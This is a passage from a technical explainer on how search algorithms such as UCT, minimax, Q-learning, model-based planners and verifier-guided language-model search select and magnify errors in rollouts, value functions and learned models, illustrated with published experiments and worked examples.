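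A search for traps of up to level 7 covered chess positions from 200 grandmaster games and 200 partly random ones. After 47 moves, counting both players', a player could move into such a trap in about 12% of the grandmaster positions and up to 15% of the others. In Go, such sudden losses are rare or impossible, because the result depends on territory across the whole board.

The researchers then took one position for each level and compared the scores that UCT gave to a trap move and to the move it ranked best. Scores ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so every trap move should have scored close to −1.

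| Level of the trap | UCT's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT might have scored the trap moves too high only because it had hardly visited them. To rule this out, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap and let it examine up to ten times as many positions as minimax needed. The level-3 trap's score soon fell to −1, but the deeper traps' scores stayed above −0.15, except in some level-7 runs that found the win.

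Random rollouts are a poor guide here because they rarely follow the winning line. The opponent needs three correct moves to win from a level-5 trap. If each is the only winning choice among 30 legal moves, a random rollout plays all three about once in 27,000 attempts. The search also contributed to the failure by spending nearly 70% of its effort in the level-5 trap on positions deeper than the end of the winning line.

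Mistakes in chess generally have severe consequences. Using deep searches by Stockfish, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that in 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move would change the winner.

Traps are less of a problem with better rollouts or a small change to the search. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that, in the board game Breakthrough, rollouts seemed to handle traps well enough if they took immediate wins, blocked immediate losses and preferred good captures. Random rollouts also coped with shallow traps when the search used MCTS-Solver, which records proven wins and losses in the tree.

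### Optimistic moves

Finnsson and Björnsson describe a similar problem, the *optimistic move*, which gives an excellent result unless the opponent immediately refutes it. Random rollouts usually miss the refutation because it is one of many possible replies.

They tested this in a version of Breakthrough, where a player wins by getting a pawn to the far side of the board. White could force a win by advancing a pawn in the middle. Another White pawn could move to within two steps of the far side, threatening to win against every reply but one. That reply captured the pawn and gave Black a forced win.

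They ran the search 1,000 times at each size and varied the number of pawns in the middle, which changed the number of legal moves:

| Middle pawns per player | Search size at which most runs chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 expansions or fewer |
| 2 | Between 1 and 2.5 million |
| 4 | Between 10 and 25 million |
| 6 | Not reached at 50 million |

With six pawns, all 1,000 runs chose the losing optimistic move after a million expansions. After 50 million, 991 runs chose an unnecessary defense against an optimistic move by Black. The search by then avoided its own mistake but still overestimated how good the same mistake would be for Black.

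### Why stronger rollouts can weaken the search

A rollout policy can play better than another without giving better values, as Gelly and Silver (2007) found for Go on a 9-by-9 board in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*. They compared random moves, the handcrafted rules of the program MoGo, and a policy learned from self-play. In direct play, the learned policy won more than 90% of games against each of the others when Gelly and Silver added little or no randomness to its choices.

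They then used each policy for the rollouts in a UCT search with 5,000 simulations per move and played against the program GnuGo:

| Rollout policy | Games won by the search |
|---|---|
| Random | 8.9% |
| Learned | 9.4% |
| Handcrafted | 48.6% |

The standard error for the learned policy was 1.9 percentage points, so its rollouts were not measurably better than random ones. On 200 positions with known values, the learned policy's rollouts also gave much less accurate averages than the handcrafted rules did.

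Gelly and Silver suggest that each policy tends to play in ways that lead to particular kinds of endings. If those endings would be unlikely in good play, the average result of its rollouts is misleading even when most individual moves are sensible. If a policy has too little randomness, its rollouts are also nearly identical, so averaging them adds little.

### Simulation balancing

Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, explain the paradox by separating a policy's strength from its balance. Let δₜ be the change in the position's true value caused by the move at step *t*, which is zero for a perfect move. The error of one rollout is the sum of these changes:

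$$z - V^*(s) = \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_T$$

A *strong* policy keeps each mistake small, while a *balanced* policy may make large mistakes that cancel out, so that its average result is correct.

They illustrate this with an artificial 100-move game in which each move loses a random number of points. The last two columns below follow from their settings, assuming each player makes 50 moves.

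| Rollout players | Average loss per move | Bias of the average | Typical scatter of one rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger but unbalanced | 0.1 and 0.2 points | 5 points | 1.6 points |
| Weaker but balanced | 0.5 points each | 0 | 5 points |

A single rollout is less reliable with the weaker players than with the stronger ones, but averaging 100 rollouts by the weaker players gives a typical error of half a point. The stronger players' average stays 5 points off no matter how many rollouts the agent runs.

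Simulation balancing trains a policy for balance directly:

1. Run rollouts from a training position, and subtract their average result from a target value.
2. Run more rollouts to estimate how each weight in the policy affects that average.
3. Adjust the weights to bring the average closer to the target.

The true values were unknown, so Silver and Tesauro took their targets from deep searches by the Go program Fuego. They tested the resulting policies on small boards, both as players and as rollout policies in a simple search that ran 100 rollouts for each legal move. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 75% of games.

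| Policy | As a player, 5×5 | In search, 5×5 | As a player, 6×6 | In search, 6×6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 1031 | 0 | 970 |
| Fuego's handcrafted rules | 356 | 689 | 374 | 785 |
| Trained to win | 947 | 1159 | 850 | 1023 |
| Trained for balance | 719 | 1367 | 658 | 1301 |

The policy trained to win played best of the four, but search worked best with the balanced policy, by more than 200 points on both boards. Moves chosen by Fuego's rules, which were designed for larger boards, were better than random moves but made the search worse when used in rollouts. Training to win reduced the error of the rollout averages at first, then increased it after 20,000 games, probably because the policy became too predictable.

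This search built no tree, and the boards were tiny. Huang, Coulom and Lin later improved the rollouts of Erica, a leading Go program, on a 9-by-9 board (*CG2010 Simulation Balancing*, 2010). They took the targets from Erica's own analysis, so the method did not need a stronger program to supply them.

### When random rollouts rank actions correctly

A search can choose the right action with inaccurate values if its rollouts rank the actions correctly. In *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, James, Konidaris and Rosman (2017) give the example of an agent that must reach square *N* on a line of squares numbered 0 to *N*, losing a point for every step. From square *s*, the best policy scores s − N, while random steps score (N + s + 1)(s − N) on average. Both scores increase with *s*, so random rollouts still rank a step toward *N* above a step away from it.

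With N = 10, square 5 is worth −5 and square 6 is worth −4, but random rollouts average −80 and −68. These averages are far too low, but square 6 still looks better, so the agent moves in the correct direction.

Random rollouts are more likely to keep this order when the value function is *smooth*, meaning that similar states have similar values. James and colleagues prove that rollouts keep the order if the value changes slowly enough from state to state. This condition is very strict, though, because with many possible endings, the difference in value between any two states can hardly exceed the difference between the two actions being compared.

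In experiments on a 10-by-10 grid, random rollouts pointed to the right action in fewer states as neighboring squares behaved less alike. In another test, UCT searched for the highest point of a curve with a jagged half that peaked at 1 and a smoother half that peaked at 0.85. It spent much of the search on the smoother half, switched to the jagged half late, and ended with an average score of only 0.67.

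Rollouts can also preserve the order of good and bad actions without smoothness. Nguyen and Ramanujan analyze artificial games in which every mistake loses the same number of points and rollouts return the final score. Random mistakes then shift the average scores of good and bad actions equally, so the gap between them stays the same at any depth. This doesn't hold for a trap, where one mistake loses the whole game.

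James and colleagues also varied the rollout policy in small trees with five actions per state. Search performed best when the policy consistently favored the right action, and worse than with random rollouts when it consistently favored a wrong one. A policy that chose the right action 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time beat random rollouts at every search size. All these experiments involved a single agent, so they don't cover errors by an opponent.

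### Rollouts inside a learned model

In a learned model, a rollout can go wrong through its choice of moves or through the model's predictions. Let V^μ be the value of a state when the rollout policy μ plays on under the real rules, and V̂^μ its value when the same policy plays on inside the model. Apart from sampling error, the total error is

$$\hat V^{\mu}(s) - V^*(s) = \underbrace{\left[\hat V^{\mu}(s) - V^{\mu}(s)\right]}_{\text{predictions}} + \underbrace{\left[V^{\mu}(s) - V^*(s)\right]}_{\text{rollout policy}}$$

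If an exact simulator is available, running the same rollout policy in it separates the two. Suppose rollouts inside the model give b2 a value of 0.8 when the true value is 0.3:

| Average of the same rollouts under the real rules | Error from the predictions | Error from the rollout policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.55 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0.3 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.15 | +0.65 |

In the last row, the two errors partly cancel, so correcting the model alone would make the value worse.

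The same comparison works for whole games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies world models that a language model writes as code from a game's rules. A UCT planner with random rollouts then uses the code to search for moves. In one test, the code omitted the rule that the player with more material wins when play reaches the move limit.

The planner won 40.4% of its games with this model against the same planner with the exact rules, counting draws as half a win. When both sides had the exact rules, the figure was 49.5%. The rollout policy and search budget were the same, so the difference of 9.1 percentage points measures the harm done by the model. Measuring the harm done by random rollouts, which affected both sides, would require keeping the exact rules and changing the rollout policy.

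Errors from the model and the rollout policy can also interact. The missing rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A better rollout policy would probably simulate more games that the missing rule should decide, so it could reduce the error from the policy but increase the error from the model. Random rollouts have a different weakness in a neural model like MuZero's, where errors grow over long sequences of unfamiliar actions.

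### What a value function gains and loses

A value function scores a leaf in one step and can reflect far better play than a rollout policy produces. It also avoids the long sequences of predictions that a rollout needs in a learned model. But a value network returns the same number every time it scores the same state, so repeated evaluations can't average out its error, as Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) point out in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*.

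Rollouts that reach the end of the game also use its actual result, which a value function only estimates. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an agent that picks the action with the best average result in rollouts of some policy will do at least as well as that policy, provided the averages are accurate. This guarantee doesn't hold when the agent looks ahead using an arbitrary value function.

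Agents can combine rollouts with a learned value function. AlphaGo scored each leaf with both a value network and a rollout, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025). In the 1990s, Tesauro and Galperin cut backgammon rollouts short and used a network to score the last position. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, 11-step rollouts reduced a small network's average loss per move from 0.0152 to 0.0032.

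Replacing rollouts with a value network does not eliminate errors like those in shallow traps. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a test in which Leela Chess Zero, which uses a value network, missed a forced checkmate after searching 60 million positions. It spent 92.5% of the search on another move, partly because the winning line includes a sacrifice that looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate.

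By 2026, leading systems in the AlphaZero family used networks instead of rollouts, but rollouts remained useful where no trained value function existed. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) describe a Google DeepMind agent for unfamiliar games that can use either random rollouts or a value function written by a language model. They had no correct values to check the written functions against, so they generated several and chose the best by tournament. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (2026) also covers both rollouts and a handcrafted formula.

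Some language-model agents also have a rollout policy. One is *SYMPHONY* (2026), which plans with several different models. But in research on language-model agents, "rollout" often means one round of the tree search, even if nothing is played out from the leaf. The 20 to 50 rollouts that *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) lists for planning agents may be such rounds.

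## How search selects and magnifies errors

The errors in the example tree were large, such as a score of 0.8 for a state worth 0.3. Small errors can also mislead a search, even when they average zero. A search compares many scores and keeps the highest, and an action can score highest because it is good or because its score happens to be too high.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose an agent has 20 equally good actions, and its value function scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Each score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest score is too low only if all 20 are, which happens about once in a million decisions.

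The size of the bias follows from the same reasoning. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one error is below *x* standard deviations, and φ(x) the corresponding density. The largest of 20 errors is below *x* only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(x)²⁰. The average of the largest error is therefore

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 20\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{19}\,dx \approx 1.87\,\sigma$$

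With σ = 0.1, the winner looks about 0.19 better than it is. The bias keeps growing with more options, but ever more slowly:

| Equally good options | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations | With σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Its proof, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) presents, doesn't require errors to be normally distributed or independent. The option with the highest score scores at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's error. If the truly best option's error averages zero, the highest-scoring option's error averages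 zero or more.

The bias shrinks when the options differ clearly in quality. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time and is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations. When the spacing is two standard deviations, those figures are 92% and 0.21. Because of a simulation mistake, the original paper reported overrating of only 0.22 and 0.05.

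If all the actions are equally good, the agent gets less than it predicted but loses nothing by its choice. It loses when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.6 and the agent scores it exactly, while unfamiliar actions are each worth 0.5 and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single unfamiliar action outscores the familiar one 16% of the time. With 20 unfamiliar actions, at least one outscores it 97% of the time, so examining more options makes the agent more likely to choose a worse action.

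One correction is to shrink every score toward the average before comparing actions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) does this with a formula from plant and animal breeding, which estimates the winner's true lead over the average by multiplying its measured lead by the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If true values have a standard deviation of 0.05 and errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, that share is 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.1²), or 20%. If the winning action scores 0.20 above average, its expected true lead is only 0.04. Shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged, so the correction can change the choice only if it shrinks noisy scores more than reliable ones. The agent also needs to know how much true values vary, and, as Ben-Haim objects, it may not.

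### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning makes the same selection during training. Its target for an action is the reward plus the discounted value of the next-state action with the highest estimated value, r + γ max Q(s′,a′). In 2010 Hado van Hasselt showed that taking the maximum of noisy estimates makes these targets too high on average.

The bias can accumulate, because each inflated estimate helps to set the next target. Suppose every state has 20 equally good actions with the errors described above, and let *B* be the average bias that the estimates have absorbed from training. The bias then settles where

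$$B = \gamma\,(B + 0.187)$$

With γ = 0.9, *B* is about 1.7, nine times the bias from a single choice. This is an extreme case, because real problems rarely have so many equal actions in every state, and real rewards correct some of the error.

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two estimates of each action's value. It uses one to pick the best action and the other to score it. If their errors are independent, an overestimate in the first no longer inflates the score, but an overestimate shared by both still does.

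### Shared errors and averaging

Errors that two options share have less effect on the choice between them. If the errors in any two options' scores have correlation ρ, the bias from choosing the highest-scoring option is multiplied by √(1−ρ). With 20 actions, the chosen action is overrated by 0.19 when the errors are uncorrelated and by 0.09 when ρ = 0.75. When ρ = 1, all scores are wrong by the same amount, so the chosen action is no more overrated than the rest.

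In a tree, it also matters which leaves share the error and how the backup combines them. Suppose each of the 20 actions leads to 25 leaves, and every leaf has the same true value and an error with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Backup and errors | Average error in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| Each action takes its highest leaf; independent errors | +0.30 |
| Each action takes the average of its leaves; independent errors | +0.04 |
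| Each action takes the average; all leaves under one action share an error | +0.19 |
| The opponent picks each action's lowest leaf; independent errors | −0.11 |
| All leaves in the tree share one error, under any of these backups | 0 |

Averaging works well against independent errors but doesn't reduce an error shared by all the positions in a branch, as KataGo's misjudgment of rings can be. The fourth row shows that in a two-player game, search can make the agent's estimates either too high or too low. The opponent tends to choose leaves that the agent undervalues, and with 25 replies per action, this outweighs the effect of the agent's own selection.

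Monte Carlo tree search falls between the first two rows in a single-agent problem. It averages leaf values, but it visits high-scoring actions more often, so overrated leaves get extra weight.

### Model exploitation

Selection can also favor errors that are not random. *Model exploitation* is a planner's tendency to choose plans that look good because the model or the value function is wrong about them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a simple example. A model learns from treatment strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 and predicts that the strongest treatment works best, but that treatment actually has no benefit. The model can be almost exactly right on average over the recorded data and still be wrong at the one point the optimizer picks, so checking it on fresh data of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

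*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured exploitation in a simulated four-legged robot that plans its way through a maze. The planner starts from random actions and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the predicted distance to a goal. In 720 situations, the study stopped the planner after different numbers of steps and executed the plans from the same simulator state.

The real distance, measured as a squared error in the model's internal space, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two, which the paper calls *optimism*, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7 as the search continued.

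If C is the distance to the goal, ε the optimism and *a* the plan, the direction in which the planner adjusts the plan has two parts:

$$-\nabla_a C_{\text{pred}} = -\nabla_a C_{\text{true}} + \nabla_a \epsilon$$

When search raises a plan's predicted value, part of the increase comes from improving the plan and part from a larger error in the model's prediction. Once the easy improvements are gone, most of any further increase can come from error.

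Liu and colleagues then tested whether the same model could at least choose among finished plans. In each of 300 situations, they executed eight plans from each of three sources. One source was a generator that had learned from recorded movements which actions lead to which goals. A random guess would pick the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and real ranking | Model picks the best plan | Real error of its pick | Average optimism |
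|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded movements | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned generator | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

So the model is better at evaluating proposed plans than at optimizing new ones, though its evaluations are only modestly accurate. Part of the contrast may come from the test, because eight winners of the same search may differ little in real quality and so be hard to rank, but that would not explain the difference in optimism. Recorded movements were the easiest to rank but gave the worst picks, because nobody had chosen them for the current goal.

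Over whole tasks, with three separately trained models, the original planner reached the goal 67.6% of the time. Choosing among the generator's plans without adjusting them raised this to 78.7%. Making five small adjustments to each plan before choosing raised it to 89.1%, with about a twenty-sixth of the original planner's computation. A penalty discouraged adjustments that moved a plan far from the generator's proposal. In a test on one model, success peaked at 94.7% with two adjustments and fell to 90.7% with twenty.

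### What scoring more candidates does

A planner that only chooses among proposals can still exploit errors in its model if it considers enough of them. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of candidates and the coverage of the training data in a task where a robot pushes blocks on a table. Most training clips showed a default action, with 5% showing something else at partial coverage and 0.5% at low coverage. The paper measured *regret*, the value lost by a decision, on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

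At partial coverage, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 cut the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. The same increase cut regret from 0.39 to 0.18 for a model whose training gave more weight to rare actions and to those the planner preferred. At low coverage, the standard model's regret rose only slightly with the extra candidates, from 0.75 to 0.77, perhaps because the planner penalized actions that were rare in the data.

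Simulating each candidate 16 times instead of once produced a similar pattern. With the reweighted model, regret fell from 0.17 to 0.12 at partial coverage but stayed above 0.68 at low coverage, where the main error was bias. Adding 300 clips of the missing actions helped much more, lowering regret at low coverage from 0.73 to 0.29.

Crosby and colleagues keep their robot planner close to familiar actions by searching only 13 of 60 possible directions. They report that this reduces the exploitation of errors but does not eliminate it.

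Another option is to score each action by a pessimistic estimate. In Kim and colleagues' comparison across four tasks at partial coverage, pessimistic rules based on a single model had a regret of 0.28 to 0.30, no better than the ordinary planner's 0.26. A rule based on ten models, whose predictions are more likely to differ for unfamiliar actions, had a regret of 0.24.

### Search over a language model's reasoning

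Tree search over written reasoning isolates the effect of a learned value function because the transition model is exact. A state is a partial solution, an action is the next step, and taking the action adds that step to the text. A language model proposes the steps, and a *verifier*, another learned model, acts as the value function by scoring the partial solutions.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared such a search with simply sampling complete solutions. Their search, a form of beam search, works as follows:

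1. The language model writes a set of candidate first steps.
2. The verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best eighth.
3. The language model continues each survivor in eight ways, which restores the original number of candidates.
4. The last two steps repeat until every surviving solution is complete.

The experiments used two kinds of verifier. An *outcome value model* estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, and a *process reward model* estimates whether each step is correct. The measure was *coverage*, which here, unlike earlier, means the share of problems for which at least one complete solution was right. The table shows how many percentage points the search was ahead of or behind repeated sampling on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

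| Difficulty | Outcome model, 1 solution | Outcome model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The verifier's guidance helps the search with one solution but hurts it with 32, especially on the harder problems for which people want search. On MATH, sampling overtook the search guided by an outcome model at only four solutions. Comparing by number of solutions favors the search, which used more computation because it generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept.

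To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the problems that search guided by an outcome model had failed to solve. In 11% to 23% of these failures, some step had no candidate that could still lead to the right answer. In the other 77% to 89%, every step had good candidates, but at some point the verifier ranked them all too low and the search discarded them, so a value error acted like a pruning error. Generating more candidates without keeping more of them did not help and sometimes lowered coverage, because each extra wrong candidate could be overrated and displace a right one.

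Relying less on the verifier helped somewhat. When Yu and colleagues chose the surviving candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores, the share of selection steps that kept a good candidate rose by up to 2 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and by up to 12 on MATH problems of a difficulty absent from training. A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), trained a verifier to estimate its uncertainty and used the estimate in selection. With 16 solutions on GSM8K, coverage was 90.5%, compared with 85.8% for an ordinary value model.

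Coverage measures what a search could achieve with a perfect check of the final answers, such as a proof checker. Without one, sampling also needs a verifier to pick an answer. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, made that comparison on 23 sets of math problems with a process reward model:

| Method | Average accuracy |
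|---|---|
| At least one of 8 sampled solutions is right | 79.8% |
| Verifier picks one of 8 sampled solutions | 72.7% |
| Beam search, best version | 71.9% |
| Verifier picks the best of 6 next steps each time | 71.6% |
| Verifier picks the best of 20 next steps each time | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |

Search gained nothing over sampling, although it used more computation. The verifier's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Sampling uses the scores of complete solutions, while most search methods also use the less reliable early scores. The Monte Carlo search in this test used only final scores, which may be why it ranked best among the search methods on average across the problem sets.

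Both groups used language models with 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger verifiers would remove the problem. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* still lists unreliable rewards as one of two main obstacles to this kind of search, along with the computation it requires.

### Lookahead pathology in minimax

Game researchers had found a more extreme version of the problem decades earlier. Between 1980 and 1983, Beal, Nau and Pearl showed that deeper minimax searches lead to worse decisions in certain artificial games, where the designer assigns a win or a loss to each final position independently of its neighbors. This effect is known as *lookahead pathology*.

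For example, suppose an evaluation function scores a win as a loss, or a loss as a win, in 10% of positions, with independent errors. Each player always has two moves to choose from. The search looks ahead one move by each player and applies minimax.

| Structure of the game | Chance of misjudging a lost position | Chance of misjudging a won position |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 10% | 10% |
| All positions two moves ahead have the same result | 2% | 4% |
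| A player who can win has exactly one winning move | 17% | 17% |

Minimax can still reach the right result despite most single errors when neighboring positions share a result, because the correct scores of the other positions override the wrong one. But when each win depends on a single move, one badly placed error is enough to change the result. With five moves per player instead of two, the figures in the last row rise to about 29% and 31%, while those in the row above fall to almost zero and about 1%.

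A 2010 paper by Nau and four colleagues, which Nguyen and Ramanujan summarize, combines the various explanations into three factors. Pathology is strongest when players have many moves, when neighboring positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation function has few distinct scores. Few scores mean many ties, which give no information about which action is better.

Most real games don't show this pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse moves, because one move usually changes a position only a little, so neighboring positions have similar values. Earlier researchers had shown that adding this similarity to artificial games was enough to remove the pathology. Nau and colleagues found it in some parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits, but it was not widespread. In chess as a whole, deeper search was a main reason for Deep Blue's success.

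### Critical win-loss games

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT, which averages results instead of taking best and worst cases, has the same weakness. They needed large games with adjustable difficulty and a known right move in every position, so they invented *critical win-loss games*.

Every position in such a game is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move keeps the position lost. If the player to move is winning, one move chosen at random keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, the *critical rate*. At a rate of 0, no move is wrong, and at a rate of 1, each winning position has only one right move. A program can generate positions as the search reaches them, so the game can be as large as the experiment requires.

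They modeled the leaf scores on a real evaluation function. They sampled about 100,000 chess positions in each of two ways, used deep Stockfish searches to label each position as won or lost, and recorded the score Stockfish gave it without searching. They then gave each artificial position a score drawn from the recorded scores of won positions if it was won, or of lost positions if it was lost.

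The main experiment combined two critical rates, three numbers of moves per position, two sets of leaf scores and five values of the exploration constant *c*. For each combination, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games, 50 moves deep, and ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 iterations. They divided the share of correct first moves at each number of iterations by the share at 10 iterations, so a ratio below 1 means more search made the agent worse.

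| Critical rate | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pathology in every combination |
| 0.9 | Mostly with many moves per position and a high *c* |
| 0.5 | Almost none |

The result for a rate of 1 also held in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep, and broadly held with scores from the board game Othello. Minimax with alpha-beta pruning had the same problem, especially at rates of 0.7 and above. This differs from the 2010 account in that the scores taken from Stockfish have many distinct values. UCT showed little pathology in the older artificial games, but memory limits kept those games small.

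### Worse decisions from perfect scores

The errors so far began in a score. Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that UCT can get worse when every score is exactly right. Take a game with a critical rate of 1 and two moves per position, and compare the positions that follow the right first move with those that follow the wrong one:

| Moves from the root | Won positions after the right move | Won positions after the wrong move |
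|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 4 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 5 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

At every depth, the right move leads to exactly one more won position than the wrong move, while the total number of positions doubles with each move. The difference is obvious after one move, but after ten it is only one position in 512. If UCT explores all branches evenly, its averages for the two moves become almost equal, and the order in which it adds the newest positions can decide between them. Minimax would still choose the right move from the same scores, because it scores each move by the opponent's best reply, and the opponent always has a winning reply to the wrong move.

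The theorem guarantees this outcome for a search of *N* positions if the exploration constant satisfies

$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2 \ln N}}$$

For 1,000 positions, *c* must be at least about 8,500, a value no practical program would use. The earlier worked example of UCT used 1. Nguyen and Ramanujan often observed pathology at values much lower than 8,500. In a separate test with perfect scores, pathology appeared when *c* was high, at critical rates of both 0.9 and 1.

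The bad moves here came from the averaging backup and the exploration constant, both of which a programmer chose, so these results refute the general claim that every bad move comes from a learned part. The claim still holds for minimax with exact predictions and scores and no missing actions. When minimax gets worse with depth, a wrong score is always involved, even if it matters only because of the search.

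It is less clear how often this affects real programs. Many chess positions have critical rates above 0.9, yet chess programs generally benefit from more search. One likely reason is that chess mixes these positions with ones that have low rates, since rates later in the game cluster near 0 and near 1. Another may be that a real evaluation function becomes more reliable as a win approaches, for example after a player has lost a queen, while the artificial scores are equally unreliable at every depth. Nguyen and Ramanujan did not test UCT's decisions in real games. They recommend plotting its performance against the size of the search before using it in a new domain.

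## Which errors change the decision, and how to trace them to a component

Search can turn a small error into a bad move, but many errors, including some large ones, don't affect which move the agent chooses. Before repairing an agent, a developer needs to know which errors change its choices and which component produces them.

### Equal errors, unequal plans

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a test that let them move a transition model's errors from one part of the state to another while keeping the total error the same. An agent in an 8-by-8 grid has 60 steps to fetch a key, open the only door in a wall and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a color, a bit that flips at every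 step, and two objects that move at random. They don't affect the reward or the six relevant numbers.

The planner examines every sequence of four moves and scores the resulting states with the exact value function, which depends only on the relevant variables. Differences in success between models therefore come only from their predictions. Of the 55 models, 48 use the true rules and add random noise to each prediction, in different amounts for relevant and irrelevant variables. The other seven are neural networks.

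Total error is the average squared error over all 12 variables and ten predicted steps. *Decision-relevant prediction error* (DRPE) gives each variable *j* a weight w_j, which is zero if the variable is irrelevant:

$$\text{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

Here *H* is the number of predicted steps, and ŝ and *s* are the predicted and real states. Each variable's weight reflects how much the best achievable value changes, on average, when only that variable changes. Equal weights for all six relevant variables worked just as well.

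| Model | Total error | DRPE | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant variables only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mainly on relevant variables | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |

Across all 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with DRPE. A correlation of −1 would mean that success always falls as error rises.

Part of this result follows from the design, because noise in variables that the planner never uses cannot affect its choices. Small errors in variables it does use can also be harmless. Noise of up to 0.1 grid cells per step had no effect, because the planner rounds coordinates to the nearest cell, but noise of 0.35 cells cut the success rate to 37%.

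The evidence for ordinary learned models is much weaker. Among the seven neural networks, both measures correlated with success at +0.43, when the correlation should have been negative. The network with the lowest DRPE, 0.011, reached the goal in only 4% of episodes. Its training had ignored the irrelevant variables, so its imagined states soon stopped resembling the training data.

### New tasks and rare events

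Whether a variable is relevant depends on the task. In a second task, the color determines which of two cells is the goal, and entering the other cell ends the episode with a penalty. Wang, Fan and Huang compared a model with noise on the color and a model with noise on the flipping bit. The success rate in the original task was 97% with either model. In the second task, it fell to 82% with the noisy color but stayed at 97% with the noisy flipping bit.

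A tie became a gap of 15 points, which is not strictly the reversal of the ranking that the paper describes. The model that did worse had slightly lower total error (0.310 against 0.333), so choosing by total error would still have picked the wrong model.

Averages can also hide an error at a single decisive step. One network learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average error on the "carrying" variable was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network with better training data. But when the agent picked up the key, the network predicted 0.19 for this variable, which should have become 1, and the door opens only when the variable is above 0.5. The network therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal.

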